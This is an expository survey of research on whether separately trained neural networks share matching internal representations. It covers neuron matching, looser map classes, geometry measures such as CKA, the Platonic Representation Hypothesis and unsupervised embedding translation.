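# Whether neural networks share matching internal representations, and what should count as a match

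## What it means for two networks to correspond

Artificial neural networks learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers usually produce networks that behave almost alike but have quite different numbers inside. For more than a decade, researchers have asked whether such networks still have matching parts. For example, if some part of one network responds to curved lines, does a part of the other network do the same job? A map that pairs these parts is called a *correspondence*. Researchers disagree about how often good correspondences exist, partly because they do not all test for the same thing.

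### Layers, features and dictionaries

A network computes in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before. In most designs, the layer then passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each resulting number belongs to one *unit*, or neuron. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is an *activation*. For example, a photograph of a cat might produce (0.2, 0, 1.7, 0.4) at a layer with four units. The activations for many inputs make up the layer's *representation*. The random starting point of a training run is its *seed*.

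A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur. Sometimes a single unit tracks a feature, but researchers more often look for a direction. An activation is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the strength of a feature is how far the point lies along the feature's direction. If fur has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a two-unit layer, the activation (3, 4) contains fur at strength 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. In a famous example where lists of numbers stand for words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one direction carried gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, took this and similar findings as grounds for treating features as directions generally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, more cautiously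 call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, since two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. When each feature was absent from 90 percent of inputs, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. This error does little harm because two features seldom occur together.

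A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to undo the packing by rewriting another network's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, D the dictionary, z the list of coefficients and λ the weight of the penalty on their size. In the pentagon example, many combinations of the five directions add up to the activation (0.62, 1.90), but one of the five is (0.31, 0.95), so the combination with the smallest penalty is twice that entry and none of the other four. Each entry is a *dictionary feature*, which researchers hope coincides with a feature of the network, but it may not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as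 well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The entries also depend on the data used to train the dictionary, so two networks may still match even when their dictionaries differ.

Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Some researchers, including Cammarata, now dispute this explanation. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong account of InceptionV1, and that architectural problems and weak tools made its late layers look incoherent. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable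 Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that what a neuron adds to a model's output combined two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

Model size complicates the question of whether single neurons carry meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grew, but the number they had to keep rose about twentyfold. If single neurons carry the meaning, they are the natural parts to pair when comparing networks, but if they do not, a search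 for matching neurons can fail even between networks that share every feature.

### A worked example

Network A has two hidden units, h1 and h2. They vary independently from input to input, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and both are linear, with no ReLU behind them. The output of A is h1. Network B receives the same inputs and has the hidden units

g1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 and g2 = (h1 − h2)/√2,

and its output is (g1 + g2)/√2. Substituting, the h2 terms cancel and the output is 2h1/(√2·√2) = h1. The two networks compute the same function on every input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

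One way to test whether the two networks correspond is to pair their units. The covariance of h1 with g1 is 1/√2, because h1 is uncorrelated with h2. Both h1 and g1 have variance 1, so their correlation is also 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, one of them negative. Reordering B's units therefore doesn't improve the match, and the best single partner for h1 accounts for half its variance ((1/√2)² = 0.5).

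If we now allow mixtures of units, then h1 = (g1 + g2)/√2 and h2 = (g1 − g2)/√2, and the variance explained is 1. Allowing mixtures changes the *map class*, the kind of map that the comparison allows, but not the networks.

This map turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, which leaves the distance between any two inputs the same in B as in A. In the class notes *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) point out that some researchers look for the same vectors in two models, while others look only for the same similarities between inputs. A and B match only in the second sense, because their vectors differ.

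Interventions also show a match between directions but not between individual units. In A, setting h1 to zero eliminates the output, while setting h2 to zero has no effect. In B, setting g1 to zero leaves g2/√2 = (h1 − h2)/2, which is half the right answer plus interference from h2. No unit of B has the same effect on the output as h1, and none can be removed without effect, as h2 can. But erasing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from B's activations eliminates the output, just as removing h1 does in A. Similarly, a *probe*, a simple readout trained to recover a property from activations, has to be converted to work exactly in B. The probe for h1 in A has weights (1, 0). If it is applied to B unchanged, it reads g1, which has a correlation of 0.71 with h1. The map converts its weights to (0.71, 0.71), which recover h1 exactly.

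It is harder to say whether A and B run the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how much detail the description includes. B mixes two quantities and then unmixes them, and A does not. Describing both networks as "find h1 and report it" leaves out this difference, while describing them unit by unit includes it.

A network can match A unit by unit and still fail to match it on distances, so matching units is not simply the stricter test. Suppose a third network, C, has hidden units k1 = h1 and k2 = 10h2, with output k1. Each unit of C correlates perfectly with its partner in A. But inputs that differ only in h2 lie ten times farther apart in C than in A, so a comparison of distances would mostly reflect h2, which neither network uses to compute its output. C therefore fails the distance test that B passes, even though it passes the unit test that B fails.

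Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix Q and the second layer's by the inverse of Q leaves the network's function unchanged. They took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made its hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant, with no loss in task performance. Further requirements reduce the freedom. Among solutions with the smallest possible weights (by sum of squares), only rotations and reflections remain, and the training data alone then determine how similar the hidden representations of different inputs are. Representations must also reflect the task if the network is to be robust to noise in its weights, but not if it only has to be robust to noise in its inputs. Neither A nor B is a smallest-weight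 solution, since h2 is unnecessary in both. Real training may well make networks more similar than their shared function requires.

The example does not extend to a rotation just before a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, so the rotation would change what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that features have some reason to line up with its axes. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a privileged basis in the neurons of its MLP blocks but not in its residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. In the residual stream, a failure to match individual units is therefore little evidence that two networks differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m that trained networks resemble A and B, in that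 networks trained from two seeds learn the same features but their feature directions agree only after a rotation.

### Where the question came from and what depends on it

Li, Yosinski and colleagues gave the question its modern form in *Convergent Learning* (2015). Networks that start from different seeds often reach similar accuracy, and they asked whether such networks learn largely the same features or different sets that work equally well. Their experiment on four copies of an image classifier gave a mixed answer. They also asked whether one network's representation space might be a rotated version of another's. They had a practical motive. Averaging the weights of networks trained in parallel works badly, and pairing up the neurons first might fix that.

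Five years later, Olah and colleagues claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. This was the last of three claims that they labelled speculative and modelled on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They called their evidence anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They warned that the main risk was mistaking correlated features for the same feature. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will correlate strongly on ordinary photographs, so a high correlation between detectors in two networks is not enough to show that the networks share a feature.

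Barez and colleagues now distinguish two versions of the claim. Under *weak universality*, networks converge on similar algorithms, possibly with different internal encodings, while under *strong universality* the representations themselves converge. They judge the weak version better supported and note that recent work has found the similarity scores used to support the strong version to be fragile.

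Much practical work depends on which version holds. For example, a team that has spent months labelling one model's dictionary features and has trained a probe to flag deceptive answers may be able to reuse the labels and the probe on the next model, or may have to start again. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and consult it for every model, but that if it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few particularly important models and hope that these stop changing every year. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether conclusions transfer between model families, since most research had stayed within three families. The question also matters for theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many networks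 should depend mainly on what those networks share, and so should allow a simpler description than any single network does.

The same problem arises between a network and a person. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model's concept of "fish" matches ours on photographs like these, but not on a photograph of a fish in open water. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural human description. Interpreting a model's concepts in human terms requires a correspondence that still holds in such cases.

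### What to ask of a match

People arguing about universality tend to conflate three questions: whether matches exist, what should count as a match, and which published results meet that standard. Networks A, B and C show why the standard has to be set before looking for matches. The definition of a feature can also determine in advance whether networks share features. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. Large networks then share features almost by definition.

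A *clean* correspondence, in the loose sense common to most of the debate, is simple, accurate on new inputs and true to what the paired parts do. Eight criteria make this more exact:

1. A simple map, at its strictest a reordering of units, turns one network's representation into the other's.
2. The two representations agree more than unrelated representations of the same size would agree by chance.
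3. The features are themselves stable, so that repeating the analysis on the same network finds them again.
4. The match was there before the comparison, and the training of a shared dictionary or map did not create it.
5. The states are interchangeable: one network can continue its computation from the other's activations once the map has converted them.
6. Paired features have equal causal effects, so that changing either one alters its own network's behaviour in the same way.
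7. Both networks run the same algorithm, with the same intermediate quantities playing the same roles.
8. A theorem guarantees that a translation exists whenever stated conditions hold, which is the aim of recent work on "natural latents".

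## Matching neurons to neurons, and looser maps

Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. So even if two networks had learned identical units, the units would almost certainly be in different orders. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, give the number of equivalent orders as (n!)^D for a network with D hidden layers of n units, which is about 13 trillion for two layers of ten units. The strictest form of the first criterion allows the networks to differ only in the order of their units, so some reordering must pair every unit of one network with a unit of the other that behaves the same way.

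### Pairing units one to one

Researchers look for the reordering by running both networks on the same inputs and recording what every unit does. Each unit then has a long list of activations, one per input. The correlation between unit i of the first network and unit j of the second is

ρᵢⱼ = E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢτⱼ),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the two activations, μᵢ and νⱼ their means, σᵢ and τⱼ their standard deviations, and E the average over inputs. A correlation of 1 means that the two units rise and fall together exactly. Scale drops out, which is why network C in the worked example matched A unit by unit.

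The next step is to pair the units. A simple method matches each unit with its most correlated counterpart, but several units may end up with the same one. Suppose a₁ correlates at 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ correlates at 0.85 with b₁ and only 0.3 with b₂. Both have b₁ as their best partner. A one-to-one assignment uses each unit once and maximises the total correlation. Here it pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.2 for the other arrangement. Efficient algorithms can find the best assignment without trying every possible pairing.

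In 2015, Li and colleagues used both procedures on their four copies of an image classifier, a slightly modified AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their seed, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. In the convolutional layers, which apply each detector at every position in the image, they counted each detector as one unit. The table gives the share of units in one copy that had no partner in another copy with a correlation above 0.5. The last column shows the error of a linear map, which predicts each unit as a weighted sum of all units in the other copy.

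| Layer | Units with no partner above 0.5 | Error of a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.37 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.43 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.48 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.48 |

Most first-layer units had a reasonable partner, and the best pairs had correlations near 1, but hardly any fourth-layer units had a reasonable partner. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's value reveals about another's, whether or not the relationship is linear. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

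Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may represent the same information with different numbers of units. One network might use six units to represent the variety of human faces where another uses five. A one-to-one assignment would then pair one of the six with an almost unrelated unit, even though both networks represent the same variety of faces.

Li and colleagues trained linear maps with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, so that each unit had to be predicted from a few units in the other network. In the first layer, a map that used 4.7 units on average had an error of 0.235, against 0.17 without the penalty. In the second layer, a map that used 2.5 units on average had an error of 0.39, against 0.37. The harshest penalties produced errors of about 0.5 in every layer, roughly the same as a map that predicts nothing. They concluded that small groups of units in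 the two networks span the same subspaces, but that the individual directions within each subspace differ. In the first layer, they found, for example, groups of four units in each network that covered the same four dimensions.

In the three later layers, even the unrestricted map did little better than predicting nothing, and the researchers could not fully explain why. This does not show that the networks have little in common in those layers, because the map may have been poorly fitted. In conv4, a light sparsity penalty lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423. An unrestricted map can copy any sparse one, so it should never fit the data worse. Either its training had stopped short or it had fitted noise.

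Uriot and Izzo showed that the weights of two networks can be averaged if their units are matched first, as Li and colleagues had hoped, at least for small networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Plain averaging damaged the merged network, but averaging after matching preserved what the original networks had learned and produced merged networks with a better validation loss than the originals. This worked even though, according to Uriot and Izzo, many neurons capture only noise and have no clear counterpart.

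### Universal neurons and Rosetta neurons

Language models have wide layers, which makes high correlations easier to find by luck. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and the best of 3,072 correlations can be sizeable even when no real counterpart exists. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the second network's activations by a random matrix, which mixes the neurons thoroughly but keeps the information that they jointly carry. The *excess correlation* of neuron k is

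maxⱼ ρ(k, neuron j) − maxⱼ ρ(k, random mixture j).

A neuron with an excess above 0.5 counts as *universal*. In GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, 1 to 5 percent of neurons met this threshold. The test is deliberately narrow. If one network's neurons were a random rotation of the other's, the excess would be close to zero, however similar the networks were otherwise.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens of text. They found that 4.7 percent of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, and 5.7 percent at three quarters. The figure depends heavily on the threshold. At the later point, 11.3 percent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, and 2.4 percent passed 0.6. These percentages are averages over four comparisons, each between the same reference model and one of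 the others, so the share of neurons with a match in all five models cannot be larger.

Universal neurons seem to be a stable group. More than 80 percent of them were still universal at a later checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were. Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 hardly needs 94 percent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that Gemma 3 models must keep 21 to 38 percent of their neurons on each token. Nandan and colleagues may have switched off fewer of the other neurons than their wording suggests. A more convincing test would compare the universal neurons with an equal number of equally active non-universal neurons.

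Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for shared units in vision models of different kinds, including image generators, and named them *Rosetta neurons*. In their method, as Yao and Feucht describe it, two neurons match when each is among the other's k most correlated neurons. The matches could be used to edit generated pictures. Enlarging the pattern of activation across the image made the picture look zoomed in, and shifting the pattern moved the picture. Larger and better models had more Rosetta neurons, mostly in their final layers. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match and still behave quite differently. The counts are therefore not comparable with the GPT-2 percentages. The different rule may also partly explain why Li and colleagues found their best matches in the first layer, while Dravid and colleagues found most of theirs near the end.

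### From reordering to any function

When few neurons match one to one, researchers can allow a looser map. The main classes of map are below, with the number of adjustable values each has between two layers of 512 units.

| Map class | What the map may do | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Pair each unit with one other | None, only a choice among 512! orders |
| Few-to-one | Predict each unit from a handful of others | 2,560 at five per unit, plus the choice of units |
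| Rotation | Turn or flip the axes, keeping all distances | 130,816 |
| Linear | Form any weighted sums | 262,144 |
| Any function | Anything | No limit |

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define one class of maps as stricter than another if the second contains every map in the first, plus others. By this definition, neither rotations nor few-to-one maps are stricter than the other, because a rotation can mix all 512 units, which a few-to-one map cannot do, and a few-to-one map can stretch one unit tenfold, which a rotation cannot do. Reordering is stricter than both, and both are stricter than the class of all linear maps.

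A looser class of maps never lowers the best possible score, because it still includes the stricter maps, but it makes a high score less informative. For example, a weighted sum of 512 units can exactly reproduce any target values on 512 inputs, even random noise, if the activations on those inputs are linearly independent. Testing the map on new inputs exposes such false matches.

However, testing on new inputs doesn't help at the bottom of the table, where any function may serve as the map. Every layer of an image classifier is a function of the pixels, so the raw photograph predicts every layer of every such network perfectly, even on new photographs. Such a match shows only that the information is present, which we already knew.

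Rotations sit between these extremes, and the previous section described evidence that they relate the feature directions of small language models. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, tested how much a rotation leaves unexplained in a case that ought to be easy. They trained five digit classifiers until the images of each digit had almost the same activation and the ten digits lay at equal distances from one another, a state known as *neural collapse*. To compare two networks, they centred the activations and found the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖X_B Q − X_A‖, where each row of X_A and X_B is one network's activation for one image. (This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.)

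About 13 percent reconstruction error remained, and the networks could still be told apart. Truong and Phan rotated each network's final classifier into the coordinates of another network, ran it on that network's activations and recorded its average outputs for each digit. From these averages they could tell which network the classifier had come from in all 20 ordered pairs, using different images for the reference and the test. So a rotation does not make the five networks interchangeable, even though training pushes them towards the same simple geometry. These networks are very small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

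### Letting a population set the map class

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the same problem. By some estimates, the number of neurons in the neocortex differs by up to a factor of two between people, so the neurons in two human brains can't all be paired one-to-one, even though both brains have a visual system. Thobani and colleagues therefore choose which maps to allow by comparing animals with each other. Their *inter-animal transform class* is the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's neural responses from another's as accurately as possible. A computer model of the brain should then match a real brain under the same maps, in both directions, as well as another animal's brain would.

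To estimate the class, they score each candidate on its accuracy and on whether it keeps different brain areas apart. They measure separation with the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses from other areas. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.8. If a map class is so strict that nothing matches well, a might be 0.7 and b 0.8, for a score of only 0.125. Very strict maps can therefore be bad at telling areas apart, although one might expect strictness to make a comparison more discriminating.

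They first tested this on a set of AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The networks used the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of the ReLU that is always above zero. *Soft matching*, a version of one-to-one pairing that also works for layers of different sizes, was the least accurate method for predicting one network from another. It even gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4. Linear maps did better but were only moderately accurate in the middle layers.

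The cause was the softplus. Before each layer applied it, the activations of two copies were close to linearly related at every depth. The relationship weakened after the softplus and recovered by the next layer's weighted sums, an alternation that Thobani and colleagues call "zippering". They built a map that undoes the softplus, applies a linear map and then reapplies the softplus, and it predicted much better than a plain linear map. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns to do the same job was not substantially more accurate, and it blurred the distinction between layers. For these AlexNets, the best candidate for the class is therefore a linear map between activations *before* the nonlinearity.

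Li and colleagues compared activations after a ReLU, so zippering may be why their linear maps failed in the later layers. A ReLU would make the problem worse than softplus does, because it erases the differences between negative inputs. Softplus turns −1 into 0.31 and −3 into 0.05, while a ReLU turns both into zero. Comparing the same layers before the ReLU would show whether zippering is the explanation.

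Results from real brains were similar but less clear. In recordings from 31 mice, the candidate maps ranked in largely the same order, with an approximate version of the zippering map first. In human brain scans, ordinary linear maps did best, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of a nonlinearity. Restricting each map for the human data to a few inputs made it less accurate.

The rule can therefore pick a map class for artificial networks, but it cannot establish that the networks match. It assumes that members of the population have the same parts, then looks for maps that bring them into agreement. This assumption is reasonable for the visual areas of two mice, but it is the point in dispute for two training runs. If the runs had learned different features, the rule would tend to favour looser maps. The accuracy of the best class and the requirement to keep layers apart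 give some protection against this. Researchers could make better use of the rule by choosing the map class on copies of one design, then testing whether a network with a different design or different training data fits as well as another copy would. It isn't clear which population should set the standard for language models from different companies.

The class of all linear maps is probably not the final answer either. Thobani and colleagues note evidence that networks have preferred axes, meaning that some units respond alike across copies of a network and cannot be freely mixed. They propose a stricter class of maps that mix units linearly only within limited subspaces. Li and colleagues found something close to this in the first two layers of their networks.

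### Clear neurons and matching neurons

The late-2026 case that single neurons carry meaning also bears on matching. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of *neuron poles* (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs are. If both are right, an important reason to expect neuron matching to fail no longer holds.

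But this evidence concerns one network at a time. The 90 percent figure is for the neurons of a single model, and Tigges and colleagues also studied only one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Shone and Dunlap compared layers within the same model and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the base model's weights, so the neurons correspond from the outset and don't need to be matched.

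Two networks can have neurons that are easy to label but don't match. In a hypothetical set of images, one in ten shows a dog, half of the dogs are Labradors and half are poodles, and half of each breed face left and half face right. One network has a neuron for Labradors and another for poodles. A second network has a neuron for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right. Every pairing across the two networks has a correlation of 0.47, just short of the 0.5 cut-off that Li and colleagues used, and only because both neurons respond only to dogs. Either of the first network's neurons alone explains 22 percent of the variance of the "facing left" neuron. A linear map can add the Labrador and poodle neurons to get "dog", which raises the figure to 47 percent, but no linear map from these two neurons can recover which way the dog is facing.

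Size can produce the same kind of mismatch. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all legible, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons. Where a small network has one neuron for cars, a large one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. A reordering can't match one neuron to many, but a few-to-one map might, if the small network's car neuron behaves like a sum of the large network's specific ones. A few-to-one map is therefore a fairer test than a reordering for networks of different sizes, even if Cammarata's findings hold for every neuron.

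All the matching methods above compare when neurons fire, so they could pair two neurons that respond to the same text but affect the output differently. They could also miss two neurons that make the same contribution in different circumstances. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the same contribution for inputs that look unrelated. It pushes the model towards the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

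The networks in these counts are also old designs. Li and colleagues found few partners beyond the second layer in AlexNet, and *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that AlexNet's neurons are a poor basis compared with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. If Cammarata is right that architectural problems muddled the neurons of early image models, networks of the same current design may well have more neurons in common than copies of AlexNet or GPT-2 Small do. Training a small modern model from several seeds and measuring the excess correlations would test this directly.

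## Whether two networks place the same inputs close together

A second line of research compares how each network arranges its inputs, so researchers don't have to decide which neurons, or mixtures of neurons, can be matched. Two networks share a *geometry* to the extent that they place the same pairs of inputs close together and the same pairs far apart. For example, if one network gives a cat and a dog similar activations and a lorry a very different one, the other network should do the same. The comparison needs no map between the networks, and it works for layers of different widths. Researchers can also use captioned photographs to compare a vision model, which receives the photographs, with a language model, which receives the captions.

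### Two measures and their blind spots

Let each row of X be one network's activation for one of n inputs, and let Y hold the other network's activations for the same inputs in the same order, with the mean of every column subtracted. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the two tables of inner products between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Its linear version is

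CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 when the two tables are identical up to scale, and 0 when no unit of one network correlates with any unit of the other.

The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score depends only on which inputs are close to which. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) the same set in the second, the score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

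m(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

On four inputs, the two units of network A from the worked example have the activations (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), the corners of a rectangle. Network B's activations form the same rectangle, turned and flipped, and network C's form A's rectangle with its shorter side stretched tenfold. After centring, the squared activations of A's units sum to 9 and 1, and those of C's units to 9 and 100. CKA between A and C is therefore (9² + 10²) / (√(9² + 1²) · √(9² + 100²)) = 181/909, or 0.20. The nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (0, 1) in A, but in C the corresponding point is at a distance of 10, so (3, 0) is nearer. The nearest neighbours of the other three inputs change in the same way.

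| Network compared with A | Linear CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B (A rotated and flipped) | 1 | 1 |
| A with its second unit doubled | 0.95 | 1 |
| C (second unit multiplied by ten) | 0.20 | 0 |

Each measure can give a high score to two networks that differ in an important way. CKA weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it, so directions with little variation hardly count. If we replace C's first unit with unrelated noise of the same variance, and h1 and h2 vary independently as before, CKA between the original and the damaged network is 10,000/10,001. Yet C computes its output from that unit alone. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't measure the overall layout. Suppose two networks both put cats next to kittens, cars next to trucks and violins next to cellos. The first places the animals at 0 on a line, the vehicles at 1 and the instruments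 at 10, while the second swaps the vehicles and the instruments. With k = 1 the nearest-neighbour score is a perfect 1, but CKA is 0.11.

Researchers long chose between such measures mainly on mathematical grounds. In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed testing them on cases with known answers. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. CKA scores barely changed when they deleted all but the largest directions of variation, which is the blind spot just described. The later ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, contains six tests of this kind for vision, language and graph networks. One checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained with different proportions of random labels. No measure did best on every test, so a claim that two networks share a geometry needs to specify the measure.

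### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about shared geometry. It proposes that large networks of every kind are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name compares training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only these shadows and never the real things that cast them.

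The argument's first premise is that networks never observe events in the world directly, only records of them, such as a photograph and a caption of the same event. The second is that training pushes networks towards the same representation of these events, for three reasons. Each additional task rules out representations that can't support it. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks.

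The final premise concerns what the networks converge on. Huh and colleagues analysed *contrastive* learners, which learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In an idealised world, such a network f ends up with

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each of two events turns up in 10 percent of time windows and both turn up in 4 percent, they coincide four times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 1.39. The right-hand side is the same whether the network sees the events as pixels or as words. A vision model and a language model should therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

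This last step requires every event to have exactly one photograph and one caption, with nothing lost in either. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this requirement, since no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and no caption captures the experience of a solar eclipse. They suggest that representations may converge only to the extent that photographs and captions share information. The argument also depends heavily on a preference for simple solutions. Braun and colleagues' elephant example showed that a task alone does not determine a network's geometry, although in their linear networks the smallest-weight solutions did have a fixed geometry.

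*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the hypothesis confused, because a probability distribution over events is not a representation and so nothing can converge to it. This objection is fair against the slogan but weaker against the formula, which specifies a table of similarities that a network either has or lacks.

In the first part of the original evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by the ten nearest neighbours each model gave to each of 1,000 photographs of places. The models that did well on more of 19 other tasks had more neighbours in common. However, 49 of the 78 had the same small design and differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. The weaker models may have disagreed because they learned from different kinds of pictures.

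In the second part, Huh and colleagues ran language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and kept the highest score across all pairs of layers. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA was too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it made the case for convergence depend on one measure from the start. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with neighbour overlap.

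### Translating embeddings without paired examples

If two networks share enough geometry, it should be possible to translate between their representations without seeing the same text in both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage and that search engines use to find related documents. They gave their system, vec2vec, embeddings of a million passages from each of two models, with no passage in common. They trained it to produce translations that a second network, itself trained to detect translations, could not distinguish from genuine embeddings. At the same time, they trained it to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to keep similar passages similar after translation.

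Jha and colleagues tested the translations on shuffled batches of 8,192 new passages, counting a translation as correct if the closest genuine embedding belonged to the same passage. Across the 20 ordered pairs of five models, 82 to 100 percent of translations were correct. Six of these pairs are weak evidence, because they involve only the three models built on the older language model BERT, which already matched one another 99 to 100 percent of the time without translation. The other 14 pairs went from zero percent correct without translation to 82 to 100 percent with it.

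The similarity scores alone would have been misleading for the same translations. Translations from Granite to GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to their targets, where 1 means the same direction, and 95 percent were correct. A baseline method scored 0.85 but got essentially none right, presumably because GTE's embeddings of even unrelated passages point in similar directions.

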